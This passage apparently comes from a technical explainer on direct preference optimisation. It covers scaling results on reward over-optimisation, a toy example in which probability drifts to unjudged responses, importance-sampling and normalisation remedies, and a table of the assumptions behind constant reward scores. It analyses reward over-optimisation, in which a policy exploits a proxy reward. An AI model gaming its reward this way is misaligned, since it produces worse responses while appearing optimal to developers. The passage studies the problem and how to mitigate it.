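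Developers cannot detect this from the implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues note that a DPO policy is always the best KL-penalised policy for its own implicit reward. It therefore looks ideal by that measure, however bad its responses are.

### DPO's over-optimisation curves

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that direct preference methods over-optimise too. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When β was low, and so restrained the model only weakly, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

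The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, though a simple quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well. The smallest model over-optimised soonest. IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between responses, was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or no decline with the largest model. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons did not predict the quality of the policy's responses.

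Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to explain the decline. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B have the same implicit reward. If A and B start out equally likely, the policy can reach that minimum by giving each of them 50%, or by giving almost all of the probability to C, which nobody has judged. An ordinary reward model's score for C would be just as unconstrained, but in reinforcement learning the policy at least has to sample C and get a score for it, while DPO never samples C and so has no check on it during training.

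Later work, including the chi-squared regularisation experiment described earlier, has found the same decline. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute it to DPO's built-in restraint, which matches a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference policy. Once the policy moves further away, the restraint applies to responses in the old data but not to those the policy now generates. In an example with four responses, the restraint could even push in the opposite direction to a KL penalty when β was small.

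Nguyen and colleagues reweight the old comparisons with the same ratio that Ackermann and colleagues use to refit reward models, and limit the largest weights. In their experiments, this reduced over-optimisation more than other methods, especially with a small β. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes over-optimisation as a critical limitation of direct methods. It proposes a different cause, that the implicit reward is not normalised, and reports better trade-offs between response quality and general abilities after normalising it.

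Developers can also use DPO on new responses from the current policy. This makes DPO's restraint on the policy work more like a KL penalty, but the new pairs need labels. If a reward model or a language model judge provides them, its mistakes can affect the policy again.

### Which assumptions remain

The table applies the six assumptions behind a constant score to each method.

| Assumption | Checking program | Rubric and judge | DPO |
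|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer does not change | Keeps | Keeps, unless developers change the judge or the criteria | Drops: the implicit reward changes at every update |
| The same text always gets the same score | Keeps, if the program is deterministic | Drops for single runs, keeps on average | Keeps between updates |
| Nothing outside the text matters | Keeps | Keeps | Drops: the implicit reward depends on the policy |
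| One number serves all raters | Keeps | Keeps: everyone gets the same criteria and weights | Keeps |
| Preferences do not change | Keeps | Keeps while the rubric stays the same | Keeps: the comparisons are fixed |
| A response's value does not depend on its rivals | Keeps | Keeps if the judge scores each response separately | Keeps, through the Bradley-Terry model |

Giving a response the same score for every user is reasonable for a maths problem, because the correct answer does not depend on who asks. It is harder to justify for a medical question graded by a rubric, because one patient may want every possible cause and another only the next step. DPO cannot represent such differences either, and because it keeps the Bradley-Terry model, it cannot reproduce preferences that form a cycle.
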